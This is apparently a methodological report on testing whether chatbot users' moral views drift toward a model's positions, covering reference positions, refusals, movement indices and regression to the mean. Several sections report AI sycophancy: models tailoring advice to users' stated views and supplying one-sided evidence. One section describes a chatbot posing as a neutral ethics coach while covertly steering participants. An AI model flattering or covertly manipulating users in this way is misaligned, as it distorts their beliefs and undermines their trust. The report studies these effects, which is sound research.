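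Cues about a user can affect answers in later conversations. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, used ChatGPT's memory and custom-instruction features to tell it users' views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccines. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new sessions. Answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often for users with Republican-leaning views, and "democracy" and "global" more often for those with Democratic-leaning views. This was a small qualitative study of GPT-4o, but memory matters for any test that lasts months, because a chatbot may have stored a great deal about its regular users by the end.

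### Advice on moral dilemmas

Accommodation looks much weaker when users ask for advice on a moral dilemma and reveal no political identity. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Gemini models. The user described a dilemma and gave one reason for acting and one against. In some versions, the user also said early on that they thought they should or should not go ahead. A judge model rated the final advice from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do).

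When a user stated a view, the advice of GPT and the Gemini models moved toward it by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Claude's advice didn't change significantly. Two users who wanted opposite things would therefore get advice no more than about 0.26 points apart on average, although advice on single dilemmas shifted by as much as 1.5 points. The models also adapted their reasons. They used language that justified the user's preference most often in the reply right after the user stated it, which would be missed by looking only at the final verdict.

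When users gave their reasons in separate messages, the models also leaned toward whichever reason came last. Reversing the order switched the advice between for and against the action in 13% to 22% of cases. These reversals don't show that order had three times the effect of the user's view, because advice near the middle of the scale can change sides after a very small move. But users who state no preference can still affect the advice through the order in which they give their reasons.

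### Answers that resist a persona

Some moral answers hardly change even when a researcher asks the model to be someone else. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, 200 random personas that specified details such as age, religion, job and country. The models then answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a values questionnaire in character. The researchers measured inertia as

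I = 1 − H / log₂ 6,

where H is the entropy of the answers over six options. Inertia is 1 if every persona gives the same answer, 0.61 if the answers split evenly between two options, and 0 if they spread evenly over all six.

Inertia averaged 0.50 for fairness and 0.46 for harm, but only 0.17 to 0.20 for loyalty, authority and purity. About nine in ten answers on fairness and harm fell on two options. But a persona's religion made a large difference to how much it valued tradition. Lee and colleagues interpret the pattern as showing that some values are deeply embedded and others are more adaptable.

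The evidence for embedded values is weaker than it looks. Most people of any religion or job agree that hurting a defenceless animal is terrible, so a model that played every persona accurately would also show high inertia on that item. The personas didn't state a political ideology, and demographic details alone had little effect in the 2026 biography experiment. The models are also old. More recently, *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* found that moral scores changed with the character in all 15 models it tested, and that the most susceptible model was only 1.6 times as susceptible as the least. The models differed far more in how consistently they answered within one character, by over a factor of ten, and this consistency depended almost entirely on the model's family.

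### Whether a model has a stance to measure

These results support an argument that no model can supply a reference position. A model's answers change with who seems to be asking, and every prompt gives some hint about the asker. A reference position must depend on the model alone, but every measured position also depends on the apparent asker.

The view that language models are role-players strengthens the argument. On this view, the helpful assistant is one of many characters the model can play, and its opinions belong to that character. A cue about the user changes the character slightly, and the model has no underlying opinions for a researcher to find.

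A model's answers change with who seems to be asking, by amounts that range from almost nothing to a complete reversal. No prompt is perfectly neutral, but in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment the student, the retiree and the ordinary American got nearly the same answers as an asker whose identity wasn't given. A researcher can therefore estimate the model's position for users who reveal little about themselves without finding a perfectly neutral prompt.

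Even if the role-player view is correct, it doesn't affect a test for drift, because users talk to the assistant character whether or not anything underneath holds the same opinions. A researcher can also measure the character's starting position separately from its response to users. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, assigning five models a political persona changed their starting positions but hardly changed how far a user's cues moved them from there.

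The weakest step is the claim that a reference position must be the same for every user. A model can have a separate position for each kind of user, as long as the researcher fixes those positions before examining how users changed. A simple formula shows when they still predict a common direction. Let u be the user's view, b the point where the model's position would match the user's own, and a the strength of accommodation. The position the user receives is

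m = b + a(u − b),

and its distance from the user's own view is

m − u = (1 − a)(b − u).

If a is 0, every user receives b. If a is 1, the model repeats each user's view and the distance is zero. For values in between, users receive a position between their own and b, so accommodation shortens the distance but still leaves the answer on b's side of the user's view.

GPT-5.5's answers on abortion are an example. If strongly conservative users stood at 0 and strongly liberal ones at 10, and the answers to users in between fell on a straight line, then its average answers of 4.82 to the conservatives and 8.40 to the liberals give a = 0.36 and b = 7.5. That value of b is fairly close to 6.79, GPT's average answer to users who had revealed nothing. Although GPT accommodated both sides, users on either side of 7.5 would hear a position closer to 7.5 than their own, so they could still drift toward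 a common point.

When DeepSeek answered, it favoured legal abortion with every kind of user except strongly conservative ones, for whom its answers averaged 0.09. Its stance therefore doesn't change linearly with how conservative the user is. A researcher would need at least two reference positions for it, and would predict that moderately conservative users move toward supporting legal abortion while strongly conservative users stay where they are.

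For items where a is close to zero, a single default position can be used for all users. Such items probably exist, but the clearest examples, such as condemning Nazism, are of little use in a test for drift because nearly all users already agree. Contested personal dilemmas look more promising because Tennant and colleagues found only slight accommodation on them, and reasonable people disagree about the answers, so users have room to move.

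### Firmer views without a common point

A model that fully mirrors its users can change them without drawing them together. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a user who tells a chatbot what they believe and asks for evidence. The chatbot supplies examples that fit the belief instead of a fair sample. If the user treats each example as independent evidence, they grow more certain without learning anything about whether the belief is true, so beliefs across many such users get no closer to the truth.

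*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a similar chatbot, which picks whatever statement most increases the user's confidence in what they just said. The chatbot is not designed to convince anyone of either side. In the basic version, the user reasons perfectly but assumes the chatbot is impartial.

In both models, the user updates by Bayes' rule:

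new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the belief is true / chance if it is false).

Moral arguments aren't evidence in quite this sense, but someone who counts each supporting argument as a fresh reason will change their confidence in a similar way. Suppose one user is 60% confident that the law should allow assisted dying and another is 40% confident. Each hears three arguments for the side they already favour, and every argument doubles the odds for that side. The first user's odds rise from 1.5 to 12, which is 92% confidence. The second user's confidence falls to 8%. Their average is still 50%, but the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 85.

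Someone testing for drift could mistake this for movement toward the model. Suppose 70% of users start at 60, the other 30% start at 40, and the model gives a position of 80 when nobody reveals a view. After the same three arguments, the users' average rises from 54 to about 67, halfway to 80. Yet the model never argues for 80 to anyone who disagrees with it. Users who started at 40 move to 8, away from 80, and most of those who started at 60 move past 80.

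## Choosing the reference position

To test for drift, researchers need a reference position, which is the position they attribute to the model on each item and fix before they look at how users changed. Depending on the measurement, a model's support for assisted dying might be 80 out of 100 in forced ratings, 65 in essays and 55 in advice to families, while most of its everyday replies take no side. The most useful measurement is the one closest to the conversations that users will have.

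### Choosing the items

A researcher should first have the model rate the same statements, on the same scale, that users will rate before and after the study. The researcher should leave out statements on which nearly all users already agree with the model.

The model should also agree with only about half of the statements. Törnberg and Schimmel sorted the 62 Political Compass statements by direction and found that agreement counts as right-wing on 36 and left-wing on only 20, so anyone with a habit of agreeing will score too far to the right. Similarly, if the model agrees with most of the statements in a drift test, users who simply agree more readily the second time they fill in the form will seem to have moved toward the model.

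A pilot study can show where the model has a clear position, but the pilot's figures shouldn't become the reference. If a researcher keeps the 20 most extreme of 100 items, a few will be there by luck, and their true positions will be closer to the middle. Collecting fresh replies on the chosen items removes this error.

### Matching the conditions of use

Many researchers send questions through an API, the interface developers use to build software on a model, but the model may behave differently in the chat app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found nearly twice as much negative behaviour from ChatGPT-4o through the API as in the app. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction, so no fixed correction would work. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) also found systematic differences, which remained when the API ran at temperature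 zero, so the API's default sampling settings don't explain them. Neither study measured moral positions, but both give good reason to collect replies through the interface the participants will use.

Other software can add text that the researcher never sees. Huang intercepted the requests that developers' command-line programs send and found that Claude's program sent each question with descriptions of 30 tools and a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering. A researcher who measured moral views through this program would be measuring a coding assistant's views.

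The language and the amount of background also have to match. In Barmettler's referendum study, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly every question when given a short German summary, but only 13% when given the full text. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared ratings of moral vignettes in nine languages. The standard deviation across languages was 0.341 for a vignette about a predatory state and 0.040 for one about favouring relatives over merit, so a researcher can't measure the effect of language on one item and apply it to the rest.

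Within these conditions, the researcher varies wording, answer order and hints about the user in balanced sets, using a crossed design like Huang's. Pilot participants' messages are a good source of wordings, which can be weighted by how often each kind of message occurs. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend reporting both the model's answer to an unidentified asker and how that answer changes with the asker's identity.

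### Measuring a model that helps people reflect

Some people who bring a moral question to a chatbot want it to act as a facilitator, asking questions, pointing out conflicts between their beliefs and leaving the decision to them. A model's direct answers may not predict how it behaves in this role. It might favour assisted dying when asked for its opinion, yet question both sides equally when helping a user reflect.

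A facilitator can also steer people without expressing a view. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the researchers told a chatbot to act as an ethics coach "with neutral position" and to raise considerations through questions and comparisons, without judging the participant. They also told it to push participants' ratings of an immoral act, on a scale from 1 to 9, up if they were below 5 and down if they were above 5. If equal numbers of users started on each side of 5, the pushes would cancel out in an average over all of them.

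No published study seems to have measured a model's default stance to use as the reference position, so this design is a proposal. Scripted users describe a conflict between a principle and a judgement about a particular case, and each conflict comes in two mirrored versions. In the first, the user believes that lying is always wrong but thinks they were right to tell their dying grandfather, falsely, that his estranged son was on his way. In the second, the user believes that people should always spare dying people pain but thinks the same lie was wrong. Giving up the principle favours kindness in the first version and honesty in the second.

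Raters record which commitment the model questions, which considerations it raises for each side, and any revision it suggests. These can favor different sides. For example, a model might question both commitments equally but give four considerations for kindness and one for honesty. The scripted user's later messages are the same in both versions and show no preference, such as "I hadn't thought of that. What else should I consider?" The script should last several turns, because a lean can build up over a conversation, as it did in Timoneda's. Half the scripts should mention the principle first and half the case, since Tennant and colleagues found that models lean toward whichever reason comes last.

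Suppose that 80% of the replies suggesting a revision favour kindness in the first version and 40% in the second. The average is 60%, a mild lean toward kindness. In these replies, the model suggests giving up the principle 80% of the time in the first version and 60% in the second, so it tends to side with the judgement about the case, whichever value that judgement favours. A researcher who used only the first version would mistake this habit for a strong preference for kindness.

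*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, scores paired replies in a simple way that would suit this design. It gives each pair +1 for a shift toward the user's country, −1 for a shift away and 0 for neither, then averages the scores. Here, a pair would score +1 if both replies favoured kindness, −1 if both favoured honesty and 0 if they split. If the replies vary independently, the percentages above give an average of 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20.

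This score gives a direction, but not a position on the users' scale. A model that favours kindness in 60% of its suggestions doesn't necessarily stand at 60 out of 100 on any statement. The researcher can predict only the direction of change, or ask a separate group of people to read the transcripts and mark where on the users' scale each conversation seems to lead. The second option costs more, but the researcher can use the resulting position to calculate a movement index.

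### Estimating each position

For most items, the estimate is the average over wordings, with whatever weights the researcher has chosen. If the weights are equal and the model gives R replies to each of W wordings, the standard error of that average is

SE = √[σ_w²/W + σ_r²/(W × R)],

where σ_w is the standard deviation between wordings and σ_r is the standard deviation between repeated replies to the same wording. Take σ_w = 0.3 and σ_r = 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a budget of 120 replies. Asking 24 wordings five times each gives a standard error of 0.07, while asking six wordings 20 times each gives 0.13. New wordings are therefore a better use of the budget than more repeats. A spread of 0.3 is larger than the 0.10 to 0.21 that Huang found between versions of graded ratings, but free-text replies to users' own messages could easily vary more.

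The formula doesn't account for errors by the stance classifier, which can affect every wording in the same way. Fu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.63 between their judge models' average scores and human ratings of 100 replies. Hand-labelling some replies for each item would show whether the classifier shifts that item's measured position.

### Items with an uncertain direction

Suppose a model's average stance on an item is 0.1 and the effects of wording follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. The share of wordings that produce a stance below zero is

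Φ(−0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.37,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. More than a third of users would therefore get an answer on the opposite side from the average. The average itself is more certain. With 24 wordings and five replies to each, the chance that the true average is below zero is only about 8%. The 37% matters for predicting what a particular user will read, and the 8% for predicting which way the group will move.

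In a test of drift, though, the direction that counts as moving toward the model depends on whether the model is above or below the users' starting view, not zero. If users start at −0.4 on average, only about 5% of wordings would put this model below them. Researchers can use the first ratings to measure users' starting distances from the model, as long as they fix the rule for using these distances before seeing the second ratings.

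A researcher could drop uncertain items. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) treats scores from −0.1 to 0.1 as practically neutral, and the researcher could exclude every item in that range. This rule is easy to state and check, but the item above is on the boundary, so a few more replies could change whether it is excluded. The rule would also exclude the item when users start at −0.4, even though the predicted direction of their drift is clear.

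Down-weighting keeps every item but gives the uncertain ones less influence. One possible weight is the share of wordings on the predicted side of the users minus the share on the other side:

weight = 1 − 2Φ(−d/σ_w),

where d is the distance between the model and the users. With σ_w = 0.3, an item 0.1 away gets a weight of 0.26 and an item 0.5 away gets 0.90. These weights look exact, but they depend on a distance that is itself an estimate.

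The third option is to carry the uncertainty through the whole analysis. A program draws a plausible position for every item, reruns the user analysis with those positions, and repeats both steps thousands of times. If users seem to move toward the model in 95% of the runs, the result hardly depends on errors in the reference position. The program should resample whole wording templates across all items, because a template that pulls the model toward "no" can shift many items together. *Poli-Bias* resamples whole templates to calculate its uncertainty ranges.

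Carrying the uncertainty through seems best for the main analysis, because it keeps the informative items and shows how much the uncertain ones matter. Dropping the uncertain items is a useful check. If drift appears only when they are dropped, readers should know that the result depends on the cutoff.

### Refusals and neutral replies

Scoring refusals at the midpoint of the scale gives a model a position it never expressed. Suppose a model takes a side in 10% of its replies on an item, with an average stance of 0.8, and refuses in the other 90%. If the researcher scores the refusals as 0, the midpoint, the reference position becomes 0.08. A user who goes from 0.3 to 0.4 has then moved away from the reference, but toward 0.8, the average of the only stances the model expressed.

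Scoring refusals at the midpoint distorts results little when refusals are rare. Barmettler excluded models that refused more than a quarter of the survey questions, then filled in the remaining missing answers with 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Models still stood to the left of the average member of parliament when the fill-in value was 0, 25, 75 or 100.

In Timoneda's abortion conversations, refusals were the norm. When the user had revealed nothing, Claude, DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemma refused every time and so had no baseline position. Grok refused 98% of the time, so its baseline of 5.00 out of 10 came from very few answers. If E is the engagement rate and μ is the average position among the answers given, the average over all replies would have to fall between

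E × μ and E × μ + 10(1 − E),

whatever the model would have said instead of refusing. For GPT, which refused 2% of the time and otherwise averaged 6.79, the range is 6.65 to 6.85. For Grok it is 0.1 to 9.9.

This range is useful for judging what a model would say if it always answered. But users never read the missing answers, so a drift test should use the average position among the answers given and record the engagement rate beside it. If users are following the model's stated positions, they should move more on items with a higher engagement rate. Items where the model never takes a side give users no position to move toward, so researchers can use them as a comparison.

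Leaving refusals out without recording them can hide differences in how often a model refuses. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, gave three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. In one set of prompts, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Scoring refusals as ordinary replies made the models look fairer, because most of the bias measures treat a polite refusal as harmless. With refusals excluded, one judge model flagged replies about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as replies about Americans. Including refusals lowered the ratio to 2.03. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate separately from the content of the answers. In a drift test, the groups would be kinds of user, since the model may answer some much more often than others.

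Even detecting refusals takes care. In the second set of prompts, Llama wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe in 20 refusals, and a search for "can't" with a straight apostrophe missed them. That mistake alone would have reduced the ratio of refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15.

Dividing replies into answers and refusals is also too coarse. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) separates outright refusal, avoidance and replies that present several reasonable views. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, presented several views in reply to 98% of political opinion questions and never refused outright. Kashif and colleagues propose another category for replies that begin with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answer. For a reference position, those replies should count as taking a position if the answer does. A reply that endorses a balanced view, such as "I think both sides have real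 merit", belongs at the midpoint of the scale, and Timoneda counts it as a position. A reply that only lists the arguments can't be placed on the scale, but the researcher can separately score which side it makes the stronger case for.

Engagement rates also depend heavily on the task. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of political writing requests before the Swedish election, only 0.9% of 146,350 outputs were refusals. A researcher who used rates from such requests could greatly overestimate how often a model takes a side when users ask for its opinion.

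### When two measurements disagree

Suppose a survey places a model on the left and its concrete choices place it in the centre, as in the Swiss study. Users rate their agreement with the statement "The state should do more to reduce income differences" from 0 to 100. The survey puts the model at 80 and its choices put it at 55. One user's rating falls from 70 to 64.

| Source of reference position | Model's position | Distance from user at start | User's change | Movement index |
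|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 80 | 10 points | 6 points away | −60% |
| Concrete choices | 55 | 15 points | 6 points toward | 40% |

The predicted direction of movement depends on the choice of reference only for users who start between 55 and 80. Someone who goes from 30 to 36 has moved toward both positions, although the movement index is 24% with the reference at 55 and 12% with it at 80. A researcher can therefore count the users who are between the two positions at the start of the study. If there are few, the choice of reference will hardly affect the predicted direction.

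Choosing one reference in advance makes the hypothesis easy to refute, which is a strength, but the researcher might choose the wrong one. Reporting both shows that they differ, but it can make the hypothesis impossible to refute. For example, if a user starts at 70, any small change is movement toward one of the two positions. Using two tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each has a 5% chance of finding drift where none exists, the chance that at least one does can be almost 10%.

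It is better to name one as the main reference before the study and report the other as a secondary result, whatever it shows. The main reference should come from the kind of conversation participants will have. If they'll ask about real decisions, it should come from the model's concrete choices.

A study could also use the disagreement to test whether the model influences its users. Researchers would randomly assign some users to discuss general principles with the model and others to discuss particular policies, after confirming that the model's replies lean toward 80 in the first kind of conversation and 55 in the second. If it does influence them, users who start near 70 should rise in the first group and fall in the second. A national trend would move both groups the same way, so opposite changes would be much stronger evidence of the model's influence than movement toward either position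 alone.

If a model adapts its stance to its users, the researcher needs a separate reference position for each kind of user and can assign participants to one based on their first ratings. The researcher should set the rule for assigning them before anyone sees the second ratings.

### Freezing the model and the plan

A reference position describes a model at a particular time, but the model can change during a study while keeping its name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the provider changes the filters, settings or infrastructure around the same model, from product drift, in which it replaces or removes the model behind the name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in ChatGPT-5's long conversations reversed between two tests run two months apart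 under the same API name.

Some of these changes are easy to miss. Huang compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers from June and August 2026 under an identifier that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. The effect of answer order fell by about half, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the effect of reversing the question stayed at −0.273. The model had also started refusing two of the dilemmas. A researcher who checked only the reversed questions would have found no change.

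Chatbots that can search the web may also change their judgments in response to the news. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that several chatbots' scores for presidential actions differed by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points when collected 25 days apart. Part of that is ordinary variation between runs, and scores from different chatbots on the same day differed more (0.67 to 0.88 points). But the changes over time were uneven across items, so a stable average wouldn't guarantee a stable reference position.

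It is safest for researchers to build their own chat app on a dated version of a model and have participants use it. The study loses some realism, but the researchers control the version and the system prompt. The version also has to remain available until the study ends. Timoneda's rule was to test each developer's newest model, but Anthropic's newest was available only under an arrangement that would expire during data collection, so Timoneda used Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

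If participants use a public chatbot, the researcher should repeat part of the measurement at the start, middle and end of the study, and compare any changes with the model's normal variation. When Huang repeated identical prompts two to four weeks apart, two Claude models gave the same answer about 98% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna did so only 86% of the time over 3 to 14 days. A 10% change in answers would therefore be a warning sign for those Claude models but normal for Luna. If the model's position really does move, as Grok's did between releases, each user's reference should be the model's position when their conversations took place.

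Finally, the researcher should fix the reference position before looking at how users changed. If the predicted direction of change on five items depends on how the researcher weights the wordings, there could be up to 2⁵ = 32 sets of predictions. Someone who has already seen the results could unintentionally choose a set that fits them. A public registration should therefore include the items, the weights, the treatment of refusals, the estimated positions and the choice of main reference.

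Timoneda registered the systems, scripts, scoring rules and main analyses before collecting data, and dated two later amendments. In a follow-up experiment, Huang saved predictions for ten new dilemmas, along with a hash of the file (a short code that changes if anyone alters it), before examining the model's yes/no answers. Because no outside service recorded the time, readers have to trust Huang's account of which came first, a problem that a dated public registration avoids.

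## Calculating users' movement toward the reference position

Once a researcher has fixed the model's positions, each user rates the items before and after the conversations. For a single item, the movement index is the change toward the model's position divided by the initial distance from it. In the opening example, users' average on assisted dying started 25 points below the model's position and rose by 6, so the index is 6/25, or 0.24. With several items, a user may move toward the model on some and away from it on others, and the index has to combine these changes.

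### The movement index

Write a user's first ratings as a list x, their later ratings as y and the model's positions as m. The user's change is y − x, and the vector from their first position to the reference position is m − x. The movement index is

index = (y − x) · (m − x) / |m − x|².

The numerator is a dot product, found by multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The denominator is the squared length of m − x, which is the sum of its squared entries.

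Suppose a user rates three statements from 1 to 5. Their first answers are (2, 5, 4), the model's positions are (5, 5, 2) and their later answers are (3, 4, 3). The user's change is (1, −1, −1), and the vector from their first answers to the model's positions is (3, 0, −2). The dot product is 3 + 0 + 2 = 5 and the squared length of the vector to the model is 9 + 0 + 4 = 13, so the index is 5/13, or about 0.38. The user has moved 38% of the way along the line from their first answers to the model's positions. An index above 1 would mean that the user had moved past the model's positions along that line.

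The user initially agreed with the model on the second statement and then moved a point away. This move did not affect the index because the initial distance on that item was zero. In an extreme case, later answers of (5, 1, 2) would give an index of exactly 1, even though the user would now strongly disagree with the model about the second statement. The straight-line distance is therefore worth reporting too. In the original example, it fell from √13 to √6, a drop of 32%.

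The index is also a weighted average of the shares covered on each item. The user covered a third of the distance on the first statement and half on the third, with weights of 9 and 4, the squared distances. Items on which the user starts far from the model count most, so all items need the same scale. (A researcher can also give less weight to items on which the model's own position is uncertain.)

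Combining users raises a similar problem. Suppose nine users start 20 points from the model and each moves 5 points toward it, while a tenth starts 1 point away and moves 3 points further away. The first nine each have an index of 25%, but the tenth has an index of −300%, which lowers the average to −7.5%. A pooled index avoids this by dividing the sum of all users' dot products by the sum of their squared distances. Here it is 25%, which describes the group much better.

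The two methods can give different results in real data as well. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people forecast figures for a city, saw numerical advice and revised their forecasts. When the advice came from a source labelled "enterprise AI", people covered 65% of the distance to it by the pooled estimate, but only 38% by the average of each person's ratios. Because pooling weights each ratio by squared distance, the gap must come from people moving proportionally further when the advice was far from their own forecast. For a test of drift, the pooled index seems the better main measure because it is stable when some users start close to the model. Also reporting the average, excluding users who start very close, would show whether a few distant users produced the result.

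The calculation needs users' starting positions because their closeness to the model at the end, though simpler to measure, doesn't show how far they moved. Someone who finishes at 78 when the model is at 80 may have started at 77. For this reason, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) measured how far people moved when it studied how much they follow a computer model's predictions.

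### Weight of advice

Psychologists have used the one-item version of this index, called "weight of advice", since the 1990s. *Taking advice* (Harvey and Fischer, 1997) introduced an early form, and *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) defines it as the shift from a person's first estimate to their final one, divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. Yaniv asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, then showed them another student's estimate and let them revise their own. A student who first dated the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905, saw an estimate of 1830 and settled on 1885 would have moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, a weight of 0.27. The average weight across the study was also 0.27.

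Later studies found similar figures. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when its source was described as poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested a good source. With a neutral description, they moved further toward advice on subjective or uncertain questions than on questions with a definite answer. Moral questions may be more like the subjective ones, but the meta-analysis covers matters such as stock forecasts and ratings of services.

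These percentages are a poor benchmark for drift. In a typical advice study, people see a number beside their own estimate and revise it immediately, often with a bonus for accuracy. A chatbot rarely gives users a number for its position, such as 80 out of 100 on assisted dying, and users who rate the statement again three months later may not remember their first answer.

Two practices from this research could also make users appear to drift when they haven't. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* counted movement away from the advice the same as movement toward it. It also set any weight above 1 to 1, which is common practice. Neither choice matters much when nearly everyone lands between their first estimate and the advice, as happened in more than 95% of Yaniv's cases. But moral ratings taken months apart move in both directions. Suppose users start 20 points from the model, and by chance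 half move 6 points closer and half 6 points further away. The average movement is zero. If the researcher counts every negative share as zero, the average becomes 15% of the starting distance. If the researcher ignores direction, it becomes 30%.

An average can hide very different kinds of user as well. A mean weight of 0.3 could come from everyone moving 30% of the way, or from three people in ten adopting the advice completely while the rest ignore it, a problem that *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* credits to Soll and Larrick. Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, replace the ratio with a statistical model. In the version on a poster by Rebholz (2023), the final judgement of person i on item j is

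F = w × A + (1 − w) × I + error, with w = b + pᵢ + qⱼ,

where A is the advice, I the first judgement, b the average weight, and pᵢ and qⱼ are adjustments for the person and the item. Applied to drift, b would estimate overall movement, while the adjustments would show which users moved most and on which items. This model never divides by a small distance, so users who start near the reference position cause no trouble.

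### Attraction and push

The movement index suits a model that attracts users to its own position. A model could also push everyone the same way, whatever they thought at the start. If k is the share of the distance covered and p a fixed number of points, then

attraction: y = x + k(m − x)
push: y = x + p.

The table compares an attraction of 20% with a push of 5 points when the model stands at 80.

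| User's first rating | After attraction | After push |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 35 |
| 60 | 64 | 65 |
| 95 | 92 | 100 |

The user at 95 starts beyond the model's position of 80. Attraction moves that user back toward 80, while a push moves them further past it. Attraction also multiplies every gap between users by 1 − k, so the gap between the lowest and highest user shrinks from 65 points to 52. A push leaves that gap at 65. Over many conversations, attraction would bring users into agreement, while a push would shift the whole population without reducing its disagreements.

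Simulations of opinion change include both processes. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023) describes attraction as a force that grows with the distance between a person's attitude and the message, and notes that a person who averages other people's views can never leave the initial range of views. In *Individual attitude change and societal dynamics*, Lorenz, Neumann and Schröder call this process assimilation, compare it with another they call contagion, and find that different theories of persuasion produce different patterns across a population.

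Evidence from political persuasion favours a push in one direction over attraction to a particular position. Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that people of all views respond to persuasive information by moving in the same direction and by about the same amount. For example, he told Yale Alumni Magazine in *Don't argue, just talk data* that supporters and opponents of free school lunches would both become more favourable on learning that the lunches reduce dropout, but would still disagree. A chatbot that mostly supplies information and arguments might push users in this way, while one that states a definite position could attract users to it from both sides, as an adviser's numerical estimate can.

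Findings from research on advice fall between pure attraction and a pure push. Yaniv found that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own estimate, whereas under pure attraction the weight would stay the same. A pure push of 5 points would move someone 10 points from the model 50% of the distance and someone 50 points away only 10%, which is a steeper decline than most people would expect from an adviser.

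A push can also make the index misleading. Suppose the model stands at 70, half the users start at 20, the other half start at 90, and everyone rises by 5 points. The users who started at 20 have an index of 10% and those who started at 90 have an index of −25%, so the average is −7.5%, as if the group had moved away from the model. To detect a push, the researcher can measure every user's change along a shared reference direction, from the users' average starting position (here 55) to the model's. On that measure, everyone moved 5 points in the predicted direction.

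Plotting each user's change against their first rating helps to distinguish a uniform push from attraction toward the model's position. A uniform push gives a flat line, while attraction gives a line that slopes downward and crosses zero at the model's position. For *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism has not gone far enough (0) or has gone too far (10). Three groups then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views without a model. The researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough with one group and that it had gone too far with another, and gave it no stance with the third. In the control group, each extra point on the first rating went with 1.02 extra points on the later one. In the group whose model was told to maintain that feminism had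 not gone far enough, each extra point went with only about 0.77, so the people who disagreed most with the model moved furthest toward it.

A slope that looks like attraction to the model's position could also come from a push toward one end of the scale. Users who start at 0 can't go lower, so a push toward 0 moves only those who start above it. To separate the two explanations, a test needs items where the model's position is well inside the scale and many users start on each side of it.

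In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six models, either about policy proposals or, in a control group, about travel. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of views on the proposals rose by about 0.1 after the policy chats, but the difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). If the increase is real, neither account would explain it, because attraction to one point would have narrowed the spread and an equal push would have left it unchanged. Different users must instead have moved in different directions. Hewitt and colleagues suggest accommodation as one possible cause but did not test it.

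### Movement produced by noise

As the example of the imaginary model that mirrors its users showed, people who give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one the next time, because part of the first rating was noise. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can look exactly like attraction to the reference position.

Let r be the test–retest reliability, the correlation between two sets of ratings when nobody has changed their mind. If the population average is μ and the spread stays the same, the best prediction of a user's second rating is μ + r(x − μ). The expected change is therefore

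(1 − r)(μ − x).

If the model's position equals the population average μ, a user who first answers x is μ − x away from the model. On average, users will cover a share 1 − r of that distance by their second answer, even if the model has no influence on them. With a reliability r of 0.8, that share is 20%. For example, if the average is 50, people who first answer 20 will answer 26 on average the second time, so they will seem to have moved 6 of the 30 points toward the model.

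The effect is smaller when the model is far from the average. If D is the model's distance from the average in standard deviations, noise alone gives a pooled index of

(1 − r) / (1 + D²),

which is 10% at one standard deviation and 4% at two. It never becomes negative, so this kind of error always works in favour of finding drift.

The cause is that the first rating enters the calculation twice. If a user's first answer is 8 points too low by accident, a model above them seems 8 points further away than it is, and their later return to normal counts as 8 points of movement toward it. Medical researchers know the problem well. In a simulated case described in *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, patients' first and later scores were unrelated, yet the first score and the change still correlated at −0.71. When the spread is the same both times, the general formula in *Arguments for the biological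 and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* reduces to

correlation of first rating and change = −√[(1 − r)/2],

or −0.32 with a reliability of 0.8. Many trials of blood pressure drugs reported that patients with the highest pressure improved most, which suggested that the drugs worked better for them. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* reports that this pattern disappeared under suitable analysis.

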